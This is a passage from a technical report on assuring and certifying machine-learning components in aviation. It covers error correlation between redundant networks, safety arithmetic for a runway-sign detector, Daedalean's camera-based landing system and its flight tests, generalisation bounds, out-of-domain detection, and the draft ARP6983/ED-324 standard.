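With a tenth of the errors in common, both networks are wrong together only about nine times less often than a single network is wrong, instead of a hundred times less often. However accurate the networks are, adding the second can never reduce the error rate by more than a factor of 1/β. If each is wrong only once in 1,000 cases and β is still 10%, both are wrong about once in 9,900 cases, whereas independent networks would both be wrong once in a million.

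The two runway-sign networks may share at least one cause of failure, because the researchers wrote a single list of requirements for both sets of pictures. The list covers three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day. It specifies pictures taken 10 to 16 metres from the sign, but the system is supposed to recognise signs up to 75 metres away. Two people who follow this list with different simulators may leave out the same distances, and their networks may then miss the same signs.

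Engineers met this problem decades ago in programs written by people. In the experiment described earlier, from Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), each of the 27 programs was extremely reliable, but their failures were not independent. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), later analysis found that a few kinds of fault caused most of the joint failures, and other researchers identified gaps and ambiguities in specifications as an important source of shared faults. It also cites work showing that using several versions can still be worthwhile without independence. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers should use the method with care and include dependent errors in their reliability calculations.

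Research on language models has found similar patterns. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on two large collections of test results. When both models answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, which was at least about twice the baseline rates. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models and took the majority answer. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

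These figures don't carry over directly to runway signs, because language models learn from much of the same text, whereas Dmitriev's group took care to use separate pictures. The group's networks may share far fewer errors, but the group hasn't shown that they do. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that subjective reasons for expecting independence are too weak for engineers to treat it as an axiom. Different simulators, programming languages and developers are reasons of this kind.

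The developers can find out directly by running both networks on the same pictures and counting how often both are wrong. To support a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, they would need about 30,000 independent pictures without a joint error. The FlightGear test set has about 150. If each network misses one picture in 100, it will probably make only one or two mistakes on that set, too few to tell whether the mistakes tend to coincide.

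### From a limit per hour to misses per image

The error rates so far have been per picture. A safety assessment instead starts with a failure that could harm people and a limit on how often it may happen. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues carried out such an assessment in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). The system uses a network to find "no entry" signs, alerts the crew when the aircraft approaches a restricted area, and can also apply the brakes. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), Pai corrected parts of that analysis and worked out in detail how accurate the network must be, considering only the alert.

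Engineers usually divide a safety limit with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted event and branches into the failures that could cause it. They give each failure a share of the permitted probability. They leave conventional software errors out of the calculation because nobody can assign them a rate, as AVSI pointed out.

Pai departs from this practice and gives the network a probability of failure. A frozen network always gives the same answer to the same picture, but the pictures arrive in an unpredictable order, some more often than others. The probability that the network will be wrong about the next picture is the sum of the probabilities of all the pictures it gets wrong. This probability depends on the airport and the weather as well as on the network.

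The calculation then proceeds as follows.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Customary limit for a failure with a minor effect | 10⁻³ per flight hour |
| The same limit over an average flight of four hours | 4 × 10⁻³ per flight |
| Share that the fault tree gives to signs the network misses | 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight |
| Allowance for each sign, with two signs per flight | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Highest miss rate per image that meets this allowance | 12.4% |
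| Requirement, with some margin | 10% |

The effect counts as minor because the pilot is still supposed to read the signs, and the system is only extra protection in case the pilot is distracted.

The largest change comes between the fourth and fifth rows, where an allowance of two missed signs in 10,000 becomes an allowance to miss a sign in more than one image out of ten, because the network has 12 images in which to find each sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second. The pilot may take three seconds to react, during which the aircraft travels 46 metres, and it needs another 20 metres to stop at a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. The network has to be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres in which to find it in time. The aircraft covers that distance in 1.2 seconds, which is enough for 12 images at ten per second.

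A simple program then confirms the sign if the network found it in at least six of the 12 images. The system fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in each image and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

P = Σ (12 choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where "12 choose i" is the number of ways to pick i images out of 12. At p = 0.124, this gives 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is the whole allowance. At p = 0.1 it gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowance.

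The choice of formula also affects the result. The 2024 study required only five detections out of 12 and used a Poisson distribution, an approximation that works best when each event is rare. Under that approximation, the network could miss a sign in 19% of images. By the exact formula above, a network with that miss rate would fail to confirm a sign about four times in 10,000, twice the allowed rate.

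Developers must then show that the network meets the 10% limit on pictures it has not seen before. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average over N independent samples may be from the true value:

chance of being off by more than ε ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

The difference between 12.4% and 10% is 2.4 percentage points. Pai allows an error of half that, so ε = 0.012, and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it. This requires N = 26,393 independent pictures, though Pai notes that the bound is pessimistic and that other methods could need fewer. With 200 pictures, roughly the number in the first runway-sign study's main test, the same formula gives an error of 14 percentage points, which is larger than the 10% requirement itself.

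### What if the misses come together?

The 12 images of a sign come from one camera within 1.2 seconds, in the same light and perhaps through the same smear on the lens. If the network misses the sign in the first image, it will probably miss it in the second. But the formula treats each image as an independent chance to detect the sign. The table shows how much this assumption affects the result.

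| How the misses are spread | Images missed | Chance of missing a sign | Compared with the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | A quarter |
| Independently | 1% | 8 × 10⁻¹² | Far below |
| One sign in 100 missed in every image, the rest never | 1% | 10⁻² | 50 times too high |
| One sign in 10 missed in every image, the rest never | 10% | 10⁻¹ | 500 times too high |

The networks in the second and third rows would get the same score in a test that counts images, because both find the sign in 99% of them. Yet one is over a billion times more likely than the other to miss a sign completely. Real networks presumably fall between these extremes, but even a small group of consistently difficult signs is enough to push the system's failure rate over the limit. If the network always misses one sign in 1,000, the system fails five times as often as the limit allows, while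 the average miss rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but argues that the assumption of independence serves only to set the requirements, and that developers must verify the finished component with real sequences of images against all the requirements, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each sign. This is reasonable, but it means that the 10% limit for images is a design target and not proof of safety. Pai also argues that any network that meets the requirements will meet the safety objective, since random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong. This holds only if the requirements that developers have verified include the limit for each sign, because the network in the last row meets the limit for images exactly and still misses one sign in ten.

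Testers therefore need to count signs rather than images. To support a miss rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, they need about 15,000 approaches to a sign without a failure, or 7,500 flights at two signs per flight. An airline with 80 flights a day could collect the recordings in about three months while its pilots read the signs as usual. But the aircraft would pass the same signs repeatedly, so the approaches would not be fully independent either. If the recordings were made in summer, they would also include no snow.

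The result also depends on the assumptions about exposure. If an aircraft makes one-hour flights and passes two signs on each, the limit is spread over a quarter as many hours, and the allowance per sign falls to 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses a sign in 10% of images, with errors independent from image to image, would use up all of that allowance. The same network could be acceptable on a long-haul aircraft and marginal on a regional one, even if it performed identically on both.

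### What the engineer of the larger system needs

An engineer who puts a pressure sensor into an aircraft can ask the supplier for the sensor's failure rate and the temperature range in which it applies. The engineer then combines that rate with the failure rates of other parts in a fault tree. This works if the supplier's figure holds in that aircraft, and if the parts either fail independently or share only failures the engineer knows about.

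A supplier of a sign-detection network can offer a miss rate averaged over test images. That average doesn't show whether the test images match the airports on the aircraft's routes, or whether the misses cluster on particular signs, and the engineer would have to know both before using it. If the airline adds a destination where the signs are dirty or partly covered by snow, the miss rate may change even though the network is the same. Pai therefore limits the claim to a period in which the kinds of images stay the same, and asks for a careful description of the operational design domain.

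The engineer also has to know whether the network fails at the same time as the rest of the system, which in the braking example includes the pilot. The network is useful if the pilot misses a sign while looking at a checklist, because that has no effect on the camera. It is much less useful if low sun hides the sign from the pilot, since the camera may face the same glare. The safety assessment treats emergency braking as an extra layer of protection, but glare may cause both the pilot and the network to miss the sign.

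Pai's calculation also leaves out false alarms. It assumes that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for a "no entry" sign, which Pai acknowledges makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. A false warning to the pilots is a nuisance, but if the system can brake by itself, a false detection could stop an aircraft on a runway that another is about to use. Lowering the number of detections needed from six to five would make missed signs rarer and false alarms more common, so the engineer can't choose that number without knowing both rates.

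At level D, an engineer can work around much of this uncertainty because the pilot remains in charge and a failure has only a minor effect. The version that taxis without a pilot lacks this protection. If a missed sign counted as hazardous in that version, the customary limit would be 10,000 times stricter. If the limit were divided in the same way, testers would need 150 million approaches without a missed sign.

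## Landing guidance from camera images

The Swiss company Daedalean built the Visual Landing System, which finds a runway in camera images and gives the pilot the aircraft's distance from the correct landing path. This task is harder than the runway-sign system's, and Daedalean tested its system in flight, whereas the runway-sign system is only a design and its network never ran on an aircraft. Daedalean studied the Visual Landing System jointly with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and later with the FAA, and both regulators wanted to learn what evidence to ask for.

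Small aircraft need help with landing. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, the report on the FAA project, cite a figure of 41% for the share of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes that happen during landing. A camera does not depend on the radio beams that guide aircraft down at large airports, which many small airfields lack, or on satellite navigation, which can fail or be jammed.

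### From pixels to a position

The camera takes six pictures a second. One neural network finds runways in the full picture, and ordinary tracking software follows them from one picture to the next. Once the pilot selects a runway, the software cuts out the area around it and shrinks it to 128 × 128 pixels. A second network reduces the runway's outline to six numbers, including the point where its sides would meet if they continued to the horizon. Ordinary geometry converts these numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation, and a filter smooths the results over time.

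The designers could have had the network locate the runway's four corners instead. But trees can hide a corner, and a small error in one corner's position causes a large error in the calculated altitude.

A single camera can't distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one farther away, so the software looks up the runway's width in a database. If the database gives 30 metres for a runway that is 33 metres wide, the software underestimates every distance by 9%.

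The second network consists of four networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. Each also estimates its own uncertainty. The software averages their answers, and wide disagreement among them suggests that the picture is unlike the training data.

The operational design domain covers daylight approaches between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles (3.7 km and 560 m) from the runway. The runway must have a hard surface and visible markings, the sun must be at least 5° above the horizon, and visibility must be at least 4 km.

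### Examples in place of a specification

One requirement for the second network is that it "shall output runway geometry corresponding to a runway within the image". To test this, an engineer has to know where the runway is in each picture. Nobody can write that down as a rule about pixels, because a runway may be pale concrete or black asphalt and may lie beside a similar-looking taxiway. Daedalean therefore had people mark the runway in each picture, and in practice these marked pictures are the specification.

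The project used more than 200,000 real images. A trained annotator took about 20 seconds to annotate each one, or about 1,100 hours in all. Daedalean added 30,000 computer-generated images, whose annotations are exact. Random crops, rotations and changes of brightness produced about 100 million variations of the training images.

The development team inspects a random sample from each batch of marked pictures and must accept or reject the batch as a whole. If it returned only the faulty pictures it found, faults outside the sample would stay in the data.

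Inspection catches careless marking well but may miss a misunderstanding that all the annotators share. On some runways, for example, the point where aircraft may first touch down lies well beyond the start of the tarmac. If every annotator marks the start of the tarmac instead, the network will learn to do the same and will score well on test pictures marked the same way. It would then pass verification even though its specification would fail validation. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the usual error measures can't reveal systematic mistakes of this kind, because these measures compare the network's output with the annotators' marks.

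### The W-shaped process

Daedalean and EASA worked out a development process for such networks in two studies. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used the landing system as its example. The second, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), first came out in 2021 and used a network that spots other aircraft.

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They work down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then back up through tests at each level. The new process looks like a W because it adds a peak in the middle, where developers verify the trained model before they convert it for the aircraft's computer.

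| Step | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | State what the network must output and in which conditions |
| 2. Data management | Collect and mark pictures from those conditions, and split them into training, validation and test sets |
| 3. Learning process management | Choose the candidate designs, the error measures and their target values before training |
| 4. Model training | Train candidates and compare them on the validation set |
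| 5. Learning process verification | Run the chosen model on the test set and study its failures |
| 6. Model implementation | Convert the model for the aircraft's computer |
| 7. Inference model verification and integration | Check the converted model again, along with its speed and the software around it |
| 8. Independent data and learning verification | Confirm that the data match the requirements and that nobody used the test set for training |
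| 9. Requirements verification | Test the network and then the whole system against the requirements |

Much of this is ordinary good practice, written down so that an inspector can check it. The most useful rule may be that developers must not see the test set during training, and that a separate team should ideally build it from the written requirements alone. If that team collects noticeably different pictures from the developers', the requirements were ambiguous.

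The process also offers a kind of traceability. Daedalean stores every set of pictures, marks and weights with a digital fingerprint and a record of the files it came from. An inspector can trace a set of weights back to the flights that supplied its training pictures, but can't tell which requirement a particular weight serves.

The landing project had no test set, an important part of the process, because the system was still in its design phase and a suitable set would have taken too much time and money. Balduzzi and colleagues used validation images instead, and they describe their work as an overview, not a full certification exercise.

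### Eighteen approaches in Florida

On 31 March 2021 a pilot from Avidyne, an avionics company, made two flights in a Cessna 182 with the system on board while FAA staff watched the system's output. The flights included 18 approaches, not counting the landing at the end of each flight.

| Runway | Approaches in the training data | Test approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Good guidance, with brief losses during deliberately sharp turns |
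| Vero Beach 12L | None | 4 | Good guidance on two, none on the other two |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | 3 | Good guidance on all three, despite severe glare on some |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Found the runway later as the light faded, but always from more than 1 nautical mile away |

On the first approach, the system found the runway from 1.9 nautical miles away, and for most of the descent its guidance stayed within 0.3° of the path recorded by GPS. The GPS positions were uncertain by about 10 metres.

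In both failures at Vero Beach, a parallel runway came into view first and the system didn't lock on to the correct one. It reported very high uncertainty and gave no guidance. A pilot who can see the runway loses little when this happens, but an aircraft landing itself would need another way to continue. Between airports, the system also briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which looked like a runway and its ends.

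On one Vero Beach approach, the system slightly underestimated the distance and altitude because the database had the wrong runway width. These estimates would have been wrong even with a perfect network.

The report gives two accounts of the evening. The FAA pilots said the system did not detect a runway they could see. According to the report's text, the system still gave useful guidance on the last approach to Sebastian and failed to engage only on the final landing at Melbourne, when it was darker than the system's limits allow. The pilots may have meant that landing. The camera's exposure was limited to 5 milliseconds, so its pictures were darker than what a person saw.

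The system gave good guidance on five of seven approaches to runways absent from the training data. Daedalean's chief executive adds, in AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA on Neural Network-Based…* (2022), a company press release, that it spotted one of these runways from almost 5 km away. This is encouraging for a prototype, but both runways were at one airport, and the team flew there on a single day. Even if none of the 18 approaches produced dangerous guidance, that would only support a claim that dangerous guidance occurs on fewer than about 15% of approaches.

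### Many pictures of few runways

Daedalean's validation pictures are more informative because the company kept several groups of them separate. The table shows errors in one of the six numbers, the distance in the picture from the near end of the runway to the point where its sides would meet. The last column shows how often the error was smaller than the standard deviation the networks output. This should be about 68% if the errors are normally distributed and those standard deviations are right. The figures come from partway through training, so the final networks may have done better.

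| Validation pictures | Median error, pixels | Exceeded by 5% of errors, pixels | Errors within the reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures from the same approaches as the training data | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| A whole approach withheld, Buochs (Switzerland) | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| A whole approach withheld, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| A whole approach withheld, Brno (Czech Republic) | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
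| Runways withheld completely | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The first row provides very little evidence about performance in new situations, because a withheld picture may have been taken a fraction of a second before or after a training picture. The median error was about ten times larger on the withheld runways.

The last column is more worrying because the networks were less accurate on new runways and their uncertainty estimates were far too low. The rest of the system relies on those estimates to weight each output.

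The 200,000 pictures came from only 14 airports, which probably explains much of the difference. More approaches to the same runways would add pictures but little variety.

Balduzzi and colleagues regularly checked their pictures for gaps against the required ranges of parameters such as distance, angle of descent, season and weather, and used the results to plan further flights. A set of pictures can cover each range well and still miss most combinations. Dividing each of the six numbers that describe the aircraft's position and orientation into five intervals gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Including four seasons and four kinds of weather raises the total to 250,000, which is more than the number of real pictures, even without counting different runways. Balduzzi and colleagues also acknowledge that a list of parameters may leave out aspects of the operating conditions that are hard to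 describe.

### No certificate yet

Neither regulator approved the system through these studies. The FAA's report states that it is not FAA policy, and the EASA study says it should not create expectations about any future approval. However, EASA used the landing system as one of the worked examples in its guidance on machine learning.

The FAA project considered the system as optional safety equipment for small private aircraft, a category with relatively light requirements. Daedalean describes its studies with the two regulators as important preparation for certifying neural networks, but there is no public sign that either regulator had certified the landing system by October 2026. In 2025 Destinus, a European maker of military drones, announced it was buying the company.

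### What a bound on generalisation promises

The W-shaped process is meant to let developers say how a network will perform on new pictures. A generalisation bound has this form: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error is at most the measured error plus ε. The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai applied to the runway signs. Solved for the number of independent test pictures, it gives

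N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Suppose a network gives a wrong answer on 0.2% of its test pictures. Its developer wants to know the true error rate to within 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points, with 99.9% confidence. Then δ = 0.001 and ln(2/δ) = 7.6, so

N = 7.6 / (2 × 0.001²) = 3.8 million

With 3.8 million pictures, the developer can claim that the true error rate is below 0.3%. Estimating the rate to within 0.001 percentage points takes 38 billion pictures, because a margin 100 times smaller needs 10,000 times as many. At 20 seconds each, marking 3.8 million pictures would take about ten person-years of work, and marking 38 billion would take more than 100,000.

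Hoeffding's inequality requires more test pictures than necessary when errors are rare, because it assumes nothing about how common they are. If the network made no mistakes on the test pictures, the formula for failure-free testing would require only about 690,000 of them to support an error rate below 0.00001 at the same confidence.

The calculation also assumes that the developers chose the network before they looked at the test results. If they test M networks and keep the best, the bound has to hold for all of them at once, so ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2M/δ). For 100 networks, the number of pictures required rises from 3.8 million to 6.1 million.

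A bound based on the training pictures is much harder to obtain, because it has to cover every network that training could have produced. Each of Daedalean's four networks has about 2.25 million weights. If each weight takes 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 72 million possible networks, and by the same formula the bound would require 25 trillion pictures. Theorists have tighter methods than this crude count, but a separate test set removes the need to cover every possible network.

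#### Why video frames don't count separately

A camera that takes six pictures a second collects 3.8 million in 176 hours. But an approach lasts about 90 seconds, and the 540 pictures taken during it show the same runway in the same weather. As with the runway signs, the network's errors will tend to occur in consecutive pictures.

Statisticians can estimate how much information such a series contains. If the errors in neighbouring pictures have a correlation of ρ, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, N pictures are worth roughly

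N × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.95, the 540 pictures from an approach are worth about 14. Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long the errors in their data stay correlated. A stricter tester would count each approach as a single sample, and 3.8 million approaches would take 95,000 hours.

#### Why a new season or camera voids the bound

The bound applies only to pictures drawn from the same mix of conditions as the test pictures. Suppose a company collects its test pictures from May to September, and the network is wrong on 0.1% of them. In winter, it is wrong on 20% of the pictures that show snow beside the runway. If half of the approaches in January are over snow, the error rate that month is about 10%, a hundred times what the company measured. The bound is still correct for the summer, and more summer pictures would not have revealed the problem.

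A new camera changes the colours, sharpness and noise of every picture. Daedalean therefore collected its data with the same cameras that the system uses in flight, although the rest of the recording equipment could differ. The company calls differences between two sets of conditions "domain gaps". In *Explainable AI* (Future Transport News, 2022), it argued that measuring these gaps and demonstrating generalisation would do more for certification than trying to explain the network.

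### Failures that an average can hide

Attackers can make a network give a wrong answer by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial inputs. The effect comes from the large number of pixels. A 128 × 128 colour picture has 49,152 values. Suppose a neuron multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. If random noise moves every value up or down by 1% of the full brightness range, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically shifts by about 0.02. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each 1% change so that they all add up, which shifts the sum by 4.9, about 222 times as much.

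Random testing is therefore very unlikely to find these pictures, and a bound on the average error can hold even if they exist. A proof like those for ACAS Xu could rule them out within a stated range of changes, but each ACAS Xu network was less than a hundredth the size of one of Daedalean's. Balduzzi and colleagues blurred squares of their runway pictures and covered parts with patches to measure how much the networks' outputs changed. This shows which parts of a picture matter, but not that every small change is harmless.

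An attacker would find it hard to alter the pictures inside an aircraft's computer, but could paint the ground or lay out panels near a runway. Smoothing over time helps against a single bad picture but not against paint, which appears in every picture.

The second failure can happen without an attacker. Many solutions usually fit the training data equally well, and test scores don't show which one the developer has. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting points. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones. The group found a similar pattern in networks that detect eye disease, which scored alike on ordinary test pictures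 but differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

For certification, this means a test score applies only to one particular set of weights. If a developer retrains the network with a different random start and gets the same score, the new version may still behave differently in fog. Daedalean uses this effect by running four networks that perform equally well but fail on different pictures. If they disagree, something is probably wrong. But all four learned from the same 14 airports, so they can also be wrong together, as two networks trained to find runway signs can.

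### Recognising pictures outside the domain

A network produces an output for any image, including one of a river. The system therefore needs a detector that recognises inputs outside the operational design domain, and somebody has to define that domain first. Christensen and colleagues point out that a domain includes the relations between parameters as well as a range for each one. For example, safe landing speed depends on the weather. Experts can rarely list all these relations beforehand.

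Their alternative is to build the domain from recorded data. Each recorded condition xᵢ gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. A new condition x then has the score

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

If two recorded conditions each contribute 0.5, the score is 0.75. The software counts x as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. When a condition known to be outside the domain scores too high, the software narrows the functions that contribute most. The same data give the same domain in any order. The method works with measured quantities such as altitude and speed, so it can't account for features of the scene that nobody recorded. Christensen and colleagues avoid neural networks because a learned detector would need its own training and assurance.

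Daedalean designed two kinds of detector. One is ordinary software that checks whether a picture's brightness, contrast and sharpness are within limits. It also compares a rough position from satellite navigation with the runway database. This check would reject a picture of a river with two bridges, because the database has no runway there. But the position check isn't available when satellite navigation fails, which is when the landing system is supposed to serve as a backup.

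The other detector rejects a picture if the uncertainty reported by the four networks is much higher than it was during training. This can catch problems that no one thought to list. But on the withheld runways the reported uncertainty was far too low, so the detector may accept some of the pictures that most need rejecting. The flights in Florida didn't test it, because the detectors weren't finished and the team had switched them off.

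Every detector sometimes rejects good pictures and sometimes accepts bad ones, and moving its threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common. If the threshold rejects 1% of good pictures, the system will discard about five of the 540 in an approach, and the filter can easily fill gaps that small. But if the detector rejects many good pictures in a row, the pilot loses guidance.

### Reading the features of a landing network

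Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network computes by examining its internal values. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (May 2026), Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues at Stanford University applied this approach to a network that locates the four corners of a runway. They wanted to show how developers could monitor a system's understanding of its situation, which EASA asks for in its guidance along with monitoring of inputs and outputs. Romeo Valentin is also a co-author of the FAA report.

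Valentin and colleagues trained the network on pictures from four sources: a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite map services. Its median error on test pictures was 1.9 pixels, and the mean was 4.4 because some difficult pictures had much larger errors. They say that an error of more than two pixels can put the calculated position off by hundreds of metres. Parallel runways, which Daedalean's system had failed to handle at Vero Beach, were also a problem here, so the researchers indicated which runway to find by painting a small coloured square in the corner of the picture.

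The network divides a picture into 256 patches and represents each one with 384 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so the researchers looked for recurring patterns in the numbers. They found 512 patterns, which they call atoms, and could approximate each patch's numbers by combining at most eight of them. These approximations captured more than 90% of the variation in the sample the researchers checked.

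The researchers then sorted the atoms by how evenly each one occurs across the four sources. An atom present in 10% of the patches from every source probably responds to something that all the pictures share, such as the edge of a runway. An atom present in 40% of the simulator patches and no others probably responds to the simulator's graphics. The researchers called the more evenly spread half of the atoms "contentful" and the other half "stylistic". They then looked at the patches in which selected atoms were strongest. The patches for the contentful atoms showed threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizons.

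The last step of the network is simple enough to show how much each atom contributes to the predicted corners. Contentful atoms accounted for 82% of the total contribution, with a spread of 5 percentage points over five training runs. This is some evidence that the network locates runways by their shape and doesn't depend on how images from one source look.

The share of contentful atoms is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers trained a second version of the network without pretraining it on general image data. Its errors were about two-thirds larger, but contentful atoms still accounted for 80% of its total, so the measure did not distinguish the better network from the worse one. The sorting also assumes that the four sources differ in every feature irrelevant to the task. If all four had clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky would count as contentful, and the network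 might fail under cloud.

Valentin and colleagues also built a detector from the atoms. It checks each picture for 34 of them, most of which are contentful, and rejects the picture if too few are present. They tested it on pictures with a runway and on crops from the same scenes that left out all four runway corners. Given one of each, the detector scored the picture with the runway higher 96% of the time. If the scores for both kinds are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that rejects 5% of the runway pictures would accept about 20% of the crops, and one that rejects 1% would accept about 44%.

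A missing runway is also fairly easy to detect. The test did not cover fog, an unfamiliar runway or a new camera, which would worry a pilot more.

An assurance argument could still use two parts of this work. A reviewer can inspect the patches behind each atom and raise an objection if the network relies on something irrelevant, which is impossible with a list of weights. When the detector rejects a picture in flight, it can also report which features were missing, whereas a general uncertainty score gives no reason for the rejection. Neither part provides a failure rate. Valentin and colleagues say that certification would also need a written specification of which atoms should be contentful for the task, and a check that the analysis gives stable results when the network is retrained.

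## Aviation's rules for machine learning, 2021 to 2026

Daedalean's work with EASA and the FAA produced studies, but a company that wants to sell a learned component needs rules, so that it knows what evidence a regulator will accept before spending years collecting it. By October 2026 neither regulator had a complete set of rules. An international committee founded in 2019 still had only a draft standard, and EASA had proposed regulations but not adopted them. The FAA was deciding cases one at a time, including one for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes.

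### The statement of concerns

The committee belongs to SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment. Manufacturers, regulators and universities contribute. SAE International describes the committee's first job as finding out "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used" for machine learning. The resulting 61-page review, known as the statement of concerns, came out in April 2021. AIN's *SAE and EUROCAE ask whether artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2021) reports that the review also proposed uses in aircraft and on the ground, and a staged plan for a new standard.

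Much of the review concerns problems described earlier, such as weights that nobody can trace to a purpose and requirements that exist only as examples. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report a concern about the rest of the aircraft. Developers describe a network's performance with probabilities, and the engineers who build the conventional equipment around it have to account for them.

If an ordinary altimeter is guaranteed to have an error below 20 metres, the designer of an autopilot can rely on that figure. A network that estimates altitude from pictures might achieve the same accuracy in only 99.9% of them. The designer then has to decide how the autopilot should handle the other 0.1%, which at six pictures a second means one bad estimate about every three minutes.

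### The machine learning constituent

The committee's draft standard, called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to ground systems for air traffic control.

Aircraft developers normally work on two levels. System engineers decide what each system must do and assign its functions to hardware or software items. Other engineers then develop each item under DO-178C or DO-254. The draft adds a level in between, the machine learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, defines it as one or more trained models plus the data processing they need, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes".

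In Daedalean's landing system, for example, a constituent might contain the four networks that measure the runway and the software that crops and shrinks each picture for them. Suppose a programmer replaces the shrinking routine with one that blends neighbouring pixels differently. The new routine still produces pictures of 128 × 128 pixels, as its specification requires, and the networks still multiply and add correctly, so each item passes its own tests. But the networks now receive pictures that differ slightly from those they were trained on, and their errors may grow. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that, in general, engineers can't check whether the installed model still performs like the trained one by testing items individually.

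The draft follows the W-shaped process that Daedalean and EASA tried out, and its objectives cover the following activities.

| Activity | What the developers have to establish |
|---|---|
| Requirements and architecture | What the constituent must do, and how its models and data processing fit together |
| Data management | What counts as good data, how to collect and prepare it, and how to divide it into training, validation and test sets |
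| Model design | How to build, train and optimise the model |
| Validation | That the requirements and architecture are correct, complete and suitable for the intended use |
| Verification | That the data sets, the data processing and the trained model meet their requirements |
| Implementation | That the model keeps its performance when it moves to the aircraft's hardware and software |

Developers must meet more objectives and produce more paperwork if a component's failure would be more serious. Once they have described the trained model precisely enough to program it, DO-178C and DO-254 apply as usual.

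The first edition covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, meaning on examples with known right answers. It goes no higher than level C, or the equivalent levels for air traffic systems. Developers still begin by assessing what harm each failure could do, and if that assessment calls for level A or B, they can't use the standard. It also doesn't cover information security or human factors.

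The committee told the FAA that an installed model is software, and so "is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. In the same presentation, it treated safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and acceptable error. Both statements can be true only if "correct" means that the error rate is within its limit. A network that misses a sign in 9% of images would then be correct if the requirement allows 10%.

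### A standard that keeps slipping

In February 2024 the committee was preparing the draft for a vote and comparing the draft's objectives with those in EASA's guidance, according to SAE's member magazine, SAE Update (2024). SAE's first ballot ended on 7 April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, which the committee was still working through in August. EUROCAE opened its own 45-day consultation that month. At that time, the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

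The standard, ED-324, was not published in June. In October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's public list of its work, still described it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The list gave June 2027 as the target for three companion documents, which will contain supporting information, worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

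Once the standard is published, each regulator still has to recognise it as a means of compliance, as the FAA and EASA did with DO-178C. Some engineers are already designing for it. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes hardware for running neural networks. Its developers expect the standard to be recognised in Europe, and they take DO-178C and DO-254 into account in their compiler because the draft standard builds on both.

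The delay also concerns EASA, which wants the standard in time to support its regulations on AI, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. EASA will recognise the standard only if it continues to cover air traffic systems as well as aircraft, addresses the whole development of a constituent, and reflects what a wide range of companies actually do.

### Europe's framework and its missing approvals

EASA started from general principles. It published its first AI roadmap in 2020, followed by nonbinding concept papers that describe the evidence the agency is likely to want from applicants. EASA warns that the 283-page issue of March 2024 is not yet definitive guidance, though the agency can apply parts of it to a particular project through a document called a certification review item.

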